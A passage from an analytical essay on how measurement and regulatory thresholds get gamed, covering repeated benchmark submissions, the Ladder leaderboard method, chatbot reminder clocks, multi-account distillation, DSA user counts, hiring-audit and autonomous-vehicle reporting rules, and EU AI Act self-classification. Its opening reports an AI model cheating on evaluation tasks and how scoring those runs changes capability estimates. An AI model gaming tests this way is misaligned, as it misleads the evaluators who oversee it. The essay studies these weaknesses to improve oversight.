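The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model did the same things in each case. If a law imposed duties at 40 hours, METR's usual method would put GPT-5.6 Sol below the threshold, and either alternative would put it above.

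This is a measurement problem, not an accusation against OpenAI or METR. METR published all three estimates and considered none of them robust. It also believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

Each way of scoring can be defended. If the question is whether the model can do the work properly, cheating should count as failure. If the question is what the model could do without supervision, finding a way around the test may be relevant, although stealing an answer doesn't show that the model could have written the software. Discarding the runs is less neutral than it sounds, because it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. This helps explain why the interval for that method is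 so wide.

OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR changed no conclusions because of this review, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A regulator that relied on a test like this would need to set the scoring method beforehand, and preferably require the evaluator to publish the alternatives too.

### Limiting attempts

The simplest remedy is to set a fixed limit on the number of attempts, k. With p = 0.2, a developer allowed one attempt wrongly passes 20% of the time. With three attempts, the chance of wrongly passing at least once rises to 49%.

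The period a submission limit covers matters as much as the number of submissions it allows. A developer that used all 48 or so submissions that ImageNet's weekly limit allowed could turn a 1% chance of passing on each try into a 38% chance of passing at least once. A limit of three variants at a time would have a similar weakness, because the developer could start another test whenever one finished. A limit on total submissions over the life of a test, or for each model, would prevent this. The limit should also apply to the developer and its affiliates as a group, because companies can open extra accounts as easily as ordinary users can.

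A regulator would do better to require an exact number of attempts in tests for dangerous capabilities. If the rule is 100 attempts at each task, the developer can't stop after five clean answers or keep going until the average looks better.

### Registering the test and publishing every run

In *registration*, the evaluator files a dated plan before testing begins. The plan specifies the model version, the tasks, the number of attempts, the pass mark and how crashes or cheating will be treated. Anyone can later compare the plan with the report.

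In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), researchers locked the full specification before collecting any data, then ran five trials on each of three models for each set of tasks. Their software stopped if the provider returned a model version other than the one in the plan. Any later change to the specification would show in the version history.

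Researchers can also register a test before the model exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses *p-hacking*, the practice of trying many analyses until one gives the desired result. The researchers tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models, then registered their final protocol on 25 March 2026. They applied it to six models released afterwards, so nobody could have chosen the protocol by trying it on those models first.

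Registration doesn't stop a developer from registering ten tests and reporting one. The next step is to publish every run, including those stopped or withdrawn. An evaluator may have a good reason to exclude a run, such as a server failure, but should still list it with the reason. Singh and colleagues proposed a ban on withdrawing scores, which would have exposed all the private variants on Chatbot Arena.

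A log of test attempts works best if an outside evaluator or a test server keeps it. If a developer tests its own model on its own computers, probably nobody else knows how many attempts there were.

### Correcting for repeated tests

An evaluator who knows the number of tests can make each one stricter. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the acceptable chance of error by the number of tests. For example, to keep the chance of any false pass across five tests at or below 5%, the evaluator limits each test's false-pass rate to 1%. The correction works even if the tests aren't independent.

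In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) applied this correction to a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. They compared the top submission with each of the next nine. Only the eighth and ninth differed significantly from the winner, so chance could explain much of the order at the top.

A simple correction isn't enough when a developer sees each score, adjusts its system and tries again, because the earlier scores make the later systems depend on the test data. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust* (2026) proposes telling the developer only whether each change passed, and dividing the permitted error among all possible sequences of passes and failures. It also notes that reusing a benchmark often causes less overfitting (fitting to chance patterns in the test data) than worst-case theory predicts.

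### The Ladder method

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for this kind of repeated adjustment. It puts no limit on submissions, but it releases a new score only when a participant has clearly improved:

1. The participant submits a system's answers, and the server calculates the error rate on hidden data.
2. If this beats the participant's previous best by more than a set margin, the server publishes the new error rate, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
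3. Otherwise, the server shows the previous best again.

Suppose the margin is 0.2 percentage points and the best published error rate is 5.0%. A submission with an error rate of 4.9% is still reported as 5.0%, while one with 4.61% is reported as 4.6%. The participant can't learn anything from differences smaller than the margin.

Participants can exploit those differences. Blum and Hardt describe an attack in which a participant submits random yes-or-no guesses, keeps the ones that score slightly better than half, and combines them by majority vote. They simulated it with 4,000 hidden labels for the leaderboard and another 8,000 held back. Under Kaggle's normal method, the combined guesses looked much better than chance on the leaderboard but were right only about half the time on the held-back labels. Under the Ladder, the false improvement stayed small.

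With k submissions and n hidden examples, this attack can create an error on a normal leaderboard that grows like √(k/n). The Ladder's worst-case error grows like (log k / n)^(1/3). Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies the first expression by 10, but the second by only about 1.26.

Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest with 200 teams, and the rankings hardly changed. This suggests that the method does little harm to honest participants. It is weaker evidence that the method protects against overfitting, because that contest had little of it.

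The version that tracks each team's best score assumes that every team has one account. The Baidu team, with at least 30 accounts, would have had a separate ladder for each. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of hidden data needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts, so 30 accounts would require about 30 times as much. Blum and Hardt describe a more conservative version, with one ladder for each rank on the leaderboard, that doesn't assume one account per team.

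### What safety evaluators use now

Safety evaluators use some registration and documentation practices, mostly by choice. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on planning, running and reporting benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guidance as voluntary. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly advises outside evaluators to decide what they are measuring before they begin and to choose a number of trials that balances statistical power against cost. It also advises them to record any change they make during testing, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

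This comes close to registration and full disclosure, but an evaluator can follow it without filing a public plan or publishing every run. The Network's advice doesn't cover tests of AI agents, which use tools to work through long tasks, although the Network says many of the same practices apply to them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting format, goes further and records whether the people who built an evaluation publicly registered its design first.

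The EU Code of Practice has a stronger basis, because its signatories use it to show compliance with the AI Act. According to the Network, the Code requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. Reproducibility helps expose lucky results. In the opening example, a system that passed by chance would fail an independent repeat 80% of the time.

Fixed attempt budgets and the Ladder don't appear to be standard in safety evaluation. The Ladder would suit dangerous-capability tests poorly because it withholds results that don't improve on the participant's best score, and a safety evaluator needs every result. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Hiding the data makes it harder to train a model on the answers. But ImageNet's labels were hidden too, so the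 programme would still need to control how often developers can submit and how much they learn from each score.

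## What happens to usage limits when use is divided among sessions, accounts or services?

Limits on use have the same weakness as limits on test submissions. A rule might count the hours in one chat session, the requests from one account or the people who use one service. The count may restart from zero when someone moves to another session, account or service, often without knowing that a limit exists.

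### Chatbot reminders

Companion chatbots are AI systems that act as a friend or partner over many conversations. New York and California both require operators to interrupt long conversations with a reminder. New York requires one "at least every three hours for continuing AI companion interactions", according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), and it must tell users that they aren't communicating with a human. California's SB 243 sets the same interval in nearly the same wording, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, but its reminder must also suggest a break. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* explains that New York's law protects all users, while California requires the reminder only for users the operator knows are minors.

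China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft required operators to ask users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. China adopted the final measures in April 2026 after a public consultation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance*, so the two-hour threshold may have changed.

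Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* notes that New York's law doesn't specify when one interaction ends and another begins. California's reminder clause doesn't either, so it's unclear how long a pause must be before the clock restarts. The Chinese draft's "continuous use" suggests an unbroken stretch, while a "continuing" interaction could more easily include one that the user resumes after a break. An earlier version of SB 243, summarised in a California State Assembly analysis, required a notice at the start of any interaction and at least every three hours "thereafter". That wording set when the clock started but didn't explain what would stop it.

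Suppose a user chats for 2 hours 50 minutes, takes a ten-minute break, and then chats for another 2 hours 50 minutes. Under a three-hour rule, the number of reminders depends on how the operator treats the break:

| Treatment of the break | Longest time on the clock | Reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Any break resets the clock | 2 h 50 min | None |
| The clock stops, then resumes | 5 h 40 min | One, ten minutes into the second chat |
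| The clock keeps running | 5 h 50 min | One, as the second chat begins |

If any break resets the clock, a user could chat for 2 hours and 50 minutes, take a 10-minute break, and do this eight times a day, chatting for 22 hours and 40 minutes in total without a three-hour reminder.

New York's law requires a notice at the start of each interaction, but says this notice "need not exceed once per day". An operator that treats every break as the end of an interaction could therefore show one notice in the morning and no more until the next day. Without the daily cap, restarting the clock would gain the operator very little, because each new interaction would open with its own notice.

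A minimum break would fix most of the problem. Suppose the clock resets only after a pause of at least g hours. A user who stops just before each three-hour mark, and pauses for exactly g hours, can spend at most this share of the time chatting without a reminder:

3 / (3 + g)

With g at ten minutes, the share is about 95%. It falls to 75% with a one-hour pause and 27% with an eight-hour one.

The right length for the pause probably depends on what the reminder is for, and California's is meant both to suggest a break and to remind users that the chatbot isn't a person. A user who has just taken an hour off has already had a break, so restarting the clock makes some sense. The case for restarting it is weaker when a lonely or confused user needs reminding that the chatbot isn't a person, because an hour away from the screen doesn't obviously help with that.

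Most people who divide their use this way are stopping for ordinary reasons, such as dinner, and aren't gaming the rule. An operator that designed its app to close each chat after 2 hours 55 minutes and immediately open another probably would be, since it's hard to think of a commercial reason for that other than the reminder rule. A cautious operator can avoid the question by adding up each user's time over the day. An extra pop-up is a minor interruption, although users may stop reading reminders that appear too often.

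A daily total still leaves out time spent on other services. A person who chats for two hours on each of three apps run by different operators has spent six hours with chatbots, but each operator sees only two. China's measures probably don't extend to providers based abroad, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, so time on a foreign app wouldn't count under them.

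### One actor with many accounts

Opening more accounts can also get around a daily total. If a service allows L requests per account, someone with m accounts can make m × L requests without any account exceeding the limit. The Baidu team did this on a small scale when it spread its ImageNet submissions over at least 30 accounts.

In the largest alleged case in AI, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their own models on answers from its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 23 February 2026). Anthropic said the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, violating its terms of service and regional access restrictions.

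These numbers work out to about 670 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could easily send that many messages in a few weeks. Had Anthropic capped every account at 1,000 exchanges, the average account would have stayed within the cap, and 24,000 accounts could have made 24 million exchanges between them. (The average may hide big differences, because it combines three companies and some accounts were presumably much busier than others.)

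When TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, none of the three companies had publicly answered the allegations or replied to media requests. Their silence doesn't prove much. Anthropic competes with all three, and the evidence linking the accounts to them comes from its own investigation. Anthropic accepts that distillation itself is legitimate, but objects to who did it and how they got access.

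That complaint doesn't mention a numerical limit, so the companies may not have opened the accounts mainly to divide their use. Someone barred from a service needs a false account to make even one request. Whatever their reason, the provider sees thousands of moderately active customers instead of the three extremely active ones it would want to know about.

Applying limits to the person or company behind the accounts, rather than to each account, would solve this in principle. But the provider has to work out which accounts belong together, and it can miss related accounts or link unrelated ones. A university with 24,000 students might have 24,000 honest accounts that share a network and a billing address. If the provider treats them as one customer, it could cut off the whole university under a limit meant for one person. Stricter identity checks, which cloud providers could also use with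 their customers, would reduce such mistakes, but honest users would have to hand over more personal information.

### China's limits on video games

China's limits on video games are meant to apply across both sessions and accounts. From November 2019, people under 18 could play online games for 90 minutes on most days and three hours on public holidays. In September 2021, the government cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. Companies must register players under their real names.

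These rules are much better protected against restarting than the chatbot reminders. The 2019 limit covered a whole day, so a ten-minute break didn't give the player more time. The 2021 rule doesn't need a running total because it allows play only during a set hour. Real-name registration is meant to stop a child from opening a second account when time runs out on the first. But a child could still use a parent's account, and the company would record the hours as an adult's.

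In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, Zendle and colleagues (2023) tested whether the 2019 limits had reduced heavy gaming. They used records of 7.04 billion hours of play from 2.4 billion gamer profiles in China, collected through software from Unity, whose tools many developers use to build games. These records are far more reliable than asking teenagers how long they play, since those breaking the rules have a reason to lie.

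The study found no credible evidence that heavy play fell. After the rules came in, an account was 1.14 times as likely to play heavily in a given week (95% confidence interval 1.139 to 1.141). The interval is narrow because the dataset is very large. The researchers had decided before starting to disregard any change smaller than a factor of two, so they did not treat the rise as meaningful. A further analysis of the 2021 rules produced a similar result.

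The study's biggest limitation is that the researchers couldn't tell which accounts belonged to minors. If minors held a fifth of the heavily played accounts and the rules ended heavy play on all of them, heavy play would fall by only 20% overall. A modest rise among adults could hide that drop, and even without such a rise, the drop would be well short of the factor of two that the researchers were looking for. The study is therefore good evidence that the limits didn't transform gaming as a whole, but weaker evidence that they didn't change how long children played.

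The data also covered only one part of the industry, and a profile isn't necessarily one person. A child who switched from one profile to another would look like two lighter players. The study can't show why heavy play didn't fall. Children might have borrowed accounts, companies might have enforced the rules poorly, or most heavy players might have been adults. Only borrowing accounts would count as gaming the limits in the sense used here.

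The Chinese limits were compulsory, applied to whole days and required identity checks, but a study of this size did not detect a benefit. That is a reason to expect little from a chatbot reminder, which the user can dismiss in a second.

### Counting ChatGPT's users

When a rule counts people instead of hours, the result can depend on how the boundaries between services are drawn. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. These services must assess and reduce the risks they create, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data.

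Providers count users separately for each platform or search engine. According to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023), the provider averages its monthly users over six months and publishes the result at least twice a year. It should count a person only once, even if they use both the website and the app or visit from several devices. A search engine's users are the people who submit a query and see results from its index. The answers come from Commission staff and don't bind the Commission.

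A provider with close to 45 million users has an incentive to count one person's five accounts as a single user, because a lower total keeps it out of the stricter regime. Users have the opposite incentive under a usage limit, which they can try to get around by opening several accounts and appearing to be several people. The provider may also leave out bots if it can identify them, but under the guidance, avoiding double counting does not justify tracking people.

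OpenAI publishes a figure for ChatGPT search, which covers its online search features, and not for ChatGPT as a whole. The figures have risen quickly:

| Six months ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

Search Engine Land reported the first figure, up from 11.2 million in the previous period. The second comes from Digital Watch's *EU considers classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA*, the third from Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU*, and the latest from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

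Counting search separately probably kept ChatGPT below the threshold of 45 million users in March 2025. ChatGPT search was 3.7 million users short, and it seems very likely that at least that many other people used ChatGPT without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, describe even the later total of 159.1 million search users as "only a slice" of ChatGPT's users in the EU.

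The two groups can't simply be added together. If 80 million people use the chat function, 40 million use search and 30 million of them use both, the total is

80 + 40 − 30 = 90 million people

Adding the two figures would give 120 million. A regulator that combines user counts across services therefore needs to know how many users the services share, which it doesn't need to know to add up compute or revenue.

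None of this shows that OpenAI was dodging the threshold. The DSA's extra duties apply to platforms and search engines, and a chatbot that answers from its own training isn't obviously either. A separate count for search follows from the law's own categories. Relaunching a single search engine with 60 million users under two names, to get two counts of 30 million, would be different. The EU's Digital Markets Act expressly bans that manoeuvre under its own thresholds.

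On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. By then, more than a year will have passed since the search figure first exceeded the threshold.

Lawyers still disagree about how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that it covers the information retrieval function but not the chat function. Stan adds that the platform label would have given OpenAI some protection from liability, so the category with the fewest duties isn't always the best one for a company. Vermeulen and Lemoine are less sure that the chat function is excluded. They point out that the Commission's decision doesn't seem to separate ChatGPT's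 functions, and that OpenAI must assess risks from systems related to its search service, which might include the chat function. On their reading, a company could stay outside the rules for longer by counting one function separately, but once that function passed the threshold, at least some of the duties might also apply to the rest of the service.

Leaving the regime is harder than entering it. The Commission ends a designation only if the service stays below 45 million users for "an uninterrupted period of one year", in the words of the DSA as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. This is a continuity rule, but here a restart hurts the provider, because the year begins again if the service goes back above the threshold after, for example, ten months. ChatGPT search would have to lose about three quarters of its current users before the year could start.

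### What if the provider can't separate its users?

Zalando, a German online fashion shop, sells its own stock alongside products from other sellers. Only the sales by other sellers make it a platform under the DSA. Zalando claimed that this part of the business had about 30 million users, based on its share of sales. The Commission counted everyone who visited the site, over 83 million. In September 2025, the EU's General Court sided with the Commission (Court of Justice of the EU, *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation*, 2025). Zalando couldn't tell which visitors had seen information from outside sellers, partly because some products had a single page regardless of who was selling them. The Commission could therefore assume that all visitors had seen it.

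The Zalando judgment sets a sensible rule for a divided service. A provider that wants a separate, lower count must be able to identify which users belong in it, and if it can't, all users count. OpenAI is presumably better able to do this than Zalando, because its systems should record when ChatGPT searches the web. The judgment would therefore not necessarily have forced OpenAI to count all of ChatGPT's users in March 2025.

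A provider can also reduce its count by deciding that some visitors weren't users. Technius, which runs the adult video site Stripchat, reported about 31 million users after removing duplicate visitors and then deducting another 49% for people who looked at one page and left. The Commission rejected the 49% deduction because the visitor data already excluded most of those people, and arrived at about 62 million. In October 2026, the General Court held that the Commission could do this as long as it gave sufficient reasons, according to Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026). The EU still hasn't adopted a required method for counting users, so each provider chooses its own and the Commission has to find the mistakes afterwards.

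## What happens when operators decide which records count?

The company behind Stripchat used a doubtful method to count its users, but it published the result, so the Commission could challenge it. Other rules let an operator decide that its system or event isn't covered at all, and then it may never publish anything. It is sensible to let the operator judge first, since it knows its own system best, but outsiders often can't tell whether its judgement is correct or just convenient. Google's "experimental" label raised the same problem.

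### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. The city enacted the law in 2021, and it took effect in 2023, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by race and sex, post a summary of the results, and notify candidates.

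The law covers a tool if it uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation that "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. The city's 2023 rules define this phrase narrowly. The output must be the only factor in the decision, count for more than any other factor, or be used to overrule conclusions the employer reached by other means.

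Suppose an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight, an interview 30% and a work sample 30%. The law covers the software. If the employer changes the weights to 33%, 34% and 33%, the software no longer counts for more than anything else and falls outside the law, although the same people may well get the jobs. An employer could also leave the weights vague and describe the score as something recruiters merely look at. In either case, the employer decides whether the law applies and doesn't have to tell anyone what it decided.

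In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested what the public could see under this arrangement by having 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

The study can't show how many of the roughly 95% of employers with no posted audit were breaking the law. An employer without one might use no such software, use it in a way the law doesn't cover, or be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell these cases apart. If only 40 of the 391 employers used covered tools, the 18 audits would mean that 45% of those covered complied, but the figure would be 6% if 300 did.

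The study is better evidence that the law produced very little public information. It also found that nearly all the posted audits showed impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group, so if a tool picks 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Perhaps most of the tools were fair by this measure, but an employer with a bad result also had a reason to decide that the law didn't cover its tool. The study can't separate these explanations.

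The law is stricter about leaving data out of an audit than about leaving out a whole tool, which an employer doesn't have to disclose. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, an employer can exclude certain historical data, such as a particular period, but must disclose the exclusion.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforces Local Law 144. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor RiskTemplate, reports that the state auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the city had found one.

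These 17 instances of "potential" non-compliance are a stronger sign than a missing web page, but the auditors didn't establish that anyone broke the law on purpose. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), reported that the city had particular trouble spotting violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit. This is roughly what one would expect, because the main evidence that the law covers an employer is a document that only covered employers have to post. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. More inspections should help, but they won't widen the law's definition of a covered tool.

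### Tesla and California's disengagement reports

For years, California required companies testing autonomous vehicles on public roads to report their *disengagements* annually. A disengagement happened when the self-driving technology failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. So the company decided whether the vehicle was autonomous, and then whether each takeover was necessary for safety or whether, for example, the driver was only being cautious.

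The first judgement depends on a standard scale of driving automation. A Level 2 system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the human driver must stay fully engaged. At Levels 3 to 5 the system does all the driving, at least in some conditions. California's rules for autonomous vehicles start at Level 3.

Tesla has long said that its Full Self-Driving software is Level 2. In letters to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in late 2020, a Tesla lawyer explained that the feature for city streets couldn't recognise or respond to some situations, including road debris, emergency vehicles and construction zones, so the driver had to supervise it constantly. Tesla expected the version for general release to stay at Level 2. It held a California testing permit but reported no autonomous miles in most years, and its customers' drives with the software didn't count.

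Tesla's reasons for its classification are fairly good. A car that may not react to a fire engine does need a driver who is paying attention, and the classification follows from that. The DMV at first accepted Tesla's position, though it told the company in January 2022 that it was reconsidering. Six months later it accused Tesla of advertising its cars as if they could drive themselves when they couldn't. That complaint depends on Tesla's classification being right. It also shows why a company might want to describe the same product in two ways, since it gains from sounding more capable to buyers and less capable to regulators.

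The argument against Tesla's position is that the reports were meant to show how often unfinished self-driving technology failed on California's roads. Tesla was developing such technology with ordinary customers behind the wheel, and the better it worked, the more the public might have wanted to know about the failures. A rule based on what the system can do today will miss those failures. But it would be unfair to call the result evasion, because Tesla told the DMV what it was doing and why. The public learned the details only in 2021, after someone obtained the letters through a records request.

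California has since rewritten its rules, which the DMV announced on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A 2025 draft had proposed replacing disengagement reports with more detailed reports on events such as system failures and hard braking. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), the final rules tighten permits, safety documentation, reporting and enforcement for all autonomous vehicle makers, and allow vehicles over 10,000 pounds for the first time. Better reports would remove some of the discretion over which takeovers count. But stricter rules for autonomous vehicles don't by themselves cover a system that its maker correctly classifies as driver assistance.

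### The 30-second rule for crashes

The federal government's crash-reporting order applies to both Level 2 driver assistance and automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) first issued it in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025, and NHTSA still treated it as the latest in a May 2026 paperwork filing.

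A crash can count if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. This look-back window was already in the 2021 order, according to Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021). "Engaged" also includes an attempt to switch the system on during the window, even if the system refuses. Here is how the rule treats four crashes on public roads:

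| Crash | Level 2 system | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| System switches off one second before impact; a passenger goes to hospital | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Driver tries to switch it on ten seconds before impact, but it refuses; an airbag inflates | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| System stays on; a tow truck removes the car, but there is no injury or airbag deployment and no pedestrian or cyclist is struck | No report | Report within five days |
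| System switches off 40 seconds before impact; a passenger goes to hospital | No report | No report |

The five days run from when the company receives notice of the crash. Switching the system off just before impact doesn't remove the record, because the rule in the first row covers the whole half minute, regardless of the system's state at impact.

In 2022, NHTSA examined 16 crashes in which Teslas using the Autopilot driver-assistance system had hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact. That doesn't show that Tesla designed the system to hide its involvement, because software might reasonably hand over control, however late, when it suddenly recognises a situation it can't handle. But whatever the reason, a rule that counted only crashes with the system engaged at impact would have missed those in which it had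 just disengaged. Tesla also uses a look-back window in its own safety statistics, set at five seconds.

Most crashes develop in much less than 30 seconds, the time a car at 70 miles per hour takes to travel about 940 metres. To escape the reporting rule deliberately, a system would have to predict a crash and hand over control more than 30 seconds beforehand, which would usually give the driver time to avoid it. The long window also catches some irrelevant crashes. A driver might take over properly, drive for 25 seconds and then hit something through carelessness. The company still has to report that crash, but the report doesn't establish that the system caused it.

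Classification still matters under the federal order, as the third row of the table shows. A company could avoid reporting some minor crashes by calling an automated driving system Level 2. The order limits this by treating a prototype, with or without a safety driver, as an automated driving system if its maker intends the finished version to be one. Tesla's argument in California did not have to address the maker's intent for the finished version in the same way.

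NHTSA says that under earlier versions of the order, companies misreported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and vice versa. Because the errors went in both directions, they look more like confusion than evasion. NHTSA could find and correct them partly because companies file reports for both categories.

Companies also can't edit a report after submitting it, and any update becomes a new version. They must file an update if they learn something materially new about whether the system was engaged. A company that fails to report fully or truthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day. The weak point is the notice requirement, because a company can report only the crashes it hears about. A maker whose cars automatically send back crash data will hear about more crashes than one that relies on complaints and news stories.

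### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

Annex III of the AI Act lists uses of AI that the Act treats as high-risk, including many in hiring, education, credit and policing. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and arrange human oversight, among other duties. But a provider can decide under Article 6(3) that a listed system isn't high-risk because it poses no significant risk of harm.

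According to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the system must meet at least one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. Software that sorts incoming documents by type could meet the first condition. A system that profiles people, for example by using personal data to predict how well they will perform at work, never qualifies for the exemption. Many tools that rank job candidates would therefore remain high-risk, however little weight an employer gave the ranking.

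A provider might try to qualify for the exemption by splitting its system. Suppose a recruitment product has one module that extracts qualifications from CVs, another that removes duplicates and a third that produces a shortlist. The first two look narrow or preparatory when considered alone. As Cuatrecasas explains, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, deny the exemption to parts of a larger system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. This works as an aggregation rule that groups modules by the decision they contribute to, though it is only a draft interpretation.

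A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must write down its assessment before putting the system on the market, give it to national authorities if they ask, and register the system in an EU database. The Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, would have dropped the registration duty, but Parliament and the member states kept it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but removes two items from the database entry. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

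The entry no longer includes the summary of the provider's reasons or the list of member states where the system is available. It must still describe what the system is for and name the condition the provider relies on. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, objects that the cuts make it harder for outsiders to check whether companies have classified their systems correctly. That seems right, because a researcher who reads "preparatory task" in an entry can see which condition the provider chose but, without the summary, not why the provider thought it applied. Still, EDRi accepts that removing registration altogether would have been much worse, leaving "no meaningful public trace". Authorities might not even have known which providers to ask for documents.

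The Omnibus postpones the part of the Act containing Article 6 until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, so the duty to document the assessment starts then. The registration duty is in a different part, which the Omnibus didn't postpone and which has applied since 2 August 2026. But registration depends on a decision under Article 6(3), so a provider can probably argue that it has nothing to register before December 2027.

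The delay also creates another category that providers may want to be in, systems already on the market before that date. These stay outside the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit by then, later units of the same type and model are treated the same way. EDRi warns that this encourages companies to release systems early. It also gives them a reason to describe a later redesign as minor, so the version problem arises here too. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

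Article 80 of the Act provides for fines if an authority finds that a provider misclassified a system in order to avoid the high-risk requirements. The authority therefore has to establish the provider's purpose, and the written assessment can help show it. A provider that made an honest mistake can point to the reasoning in its assessment, but implausible reasoning is evidence against the provider.

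### Which decisions leave a trace?

| Rule | What remains if the operator decides the rule's main duties don't apply |
|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Nothing that the employer must publish or file |
| California's disengagement reports | No report on the system; a permit holder may report zero miles |
| Federal crash order | A report of any serious crash, whether the system is Level 2 or higher |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | A written assessment and a short public entry |

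The last two rules leave a record because they impose a small duty on a wide group and heavier duties on a narrower one. A provider can leave the high-risk category, but it has to register when it does. Under Local Law 144, the duties to audit and to publish cover the same employers, so an employer that avoids the first also avoids the second. The American frontier AI laws have much the same weakness, since a developer that calculates a total just under 10²⁶ operations doesn't have to report it. Cloud providers that classify their customers' computing workloads could leave the same gap if they recorded only the large training runs.

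Even a wide group has a boundary, and a provider could claim that its product falls outside it. It could say, for example, that its hiring product is really a tool for career advice and so isn't on the Annex III list. It would then have no need for Article 6(3), and no duty to register. The Omnibus creates a similar gap for AI inside products such as lifts and medical devices, where a system's status can depend on whether it is a "safety component". Software used solely for convenience or efficiency doesn't qualify, although the Omnibus adds that any software whose failure would endanger health or safety does. That test is harder to get around by relabelling, but a provider that misapplies it doesn't have to put its conclusion in the database.

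Evidence outside the operator's control also helps. A serious crash usually produces a police report, a hospital record and an insurance claim, so NHTSA has some chance of noticing that a company failed to report it. A rejected job applicant, by contrast, often doesn't know that software was involved. Without outside evidence, a regulator relies on the operator's own declaration. That can be a problem even when a government is checking itself. In August, City & State (2026) reported on a state audit of New York City's use of AI, which noted that the city relies on its agencies to report which tools they use.

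## How have other fields dealt with splitting and restarted clocks?

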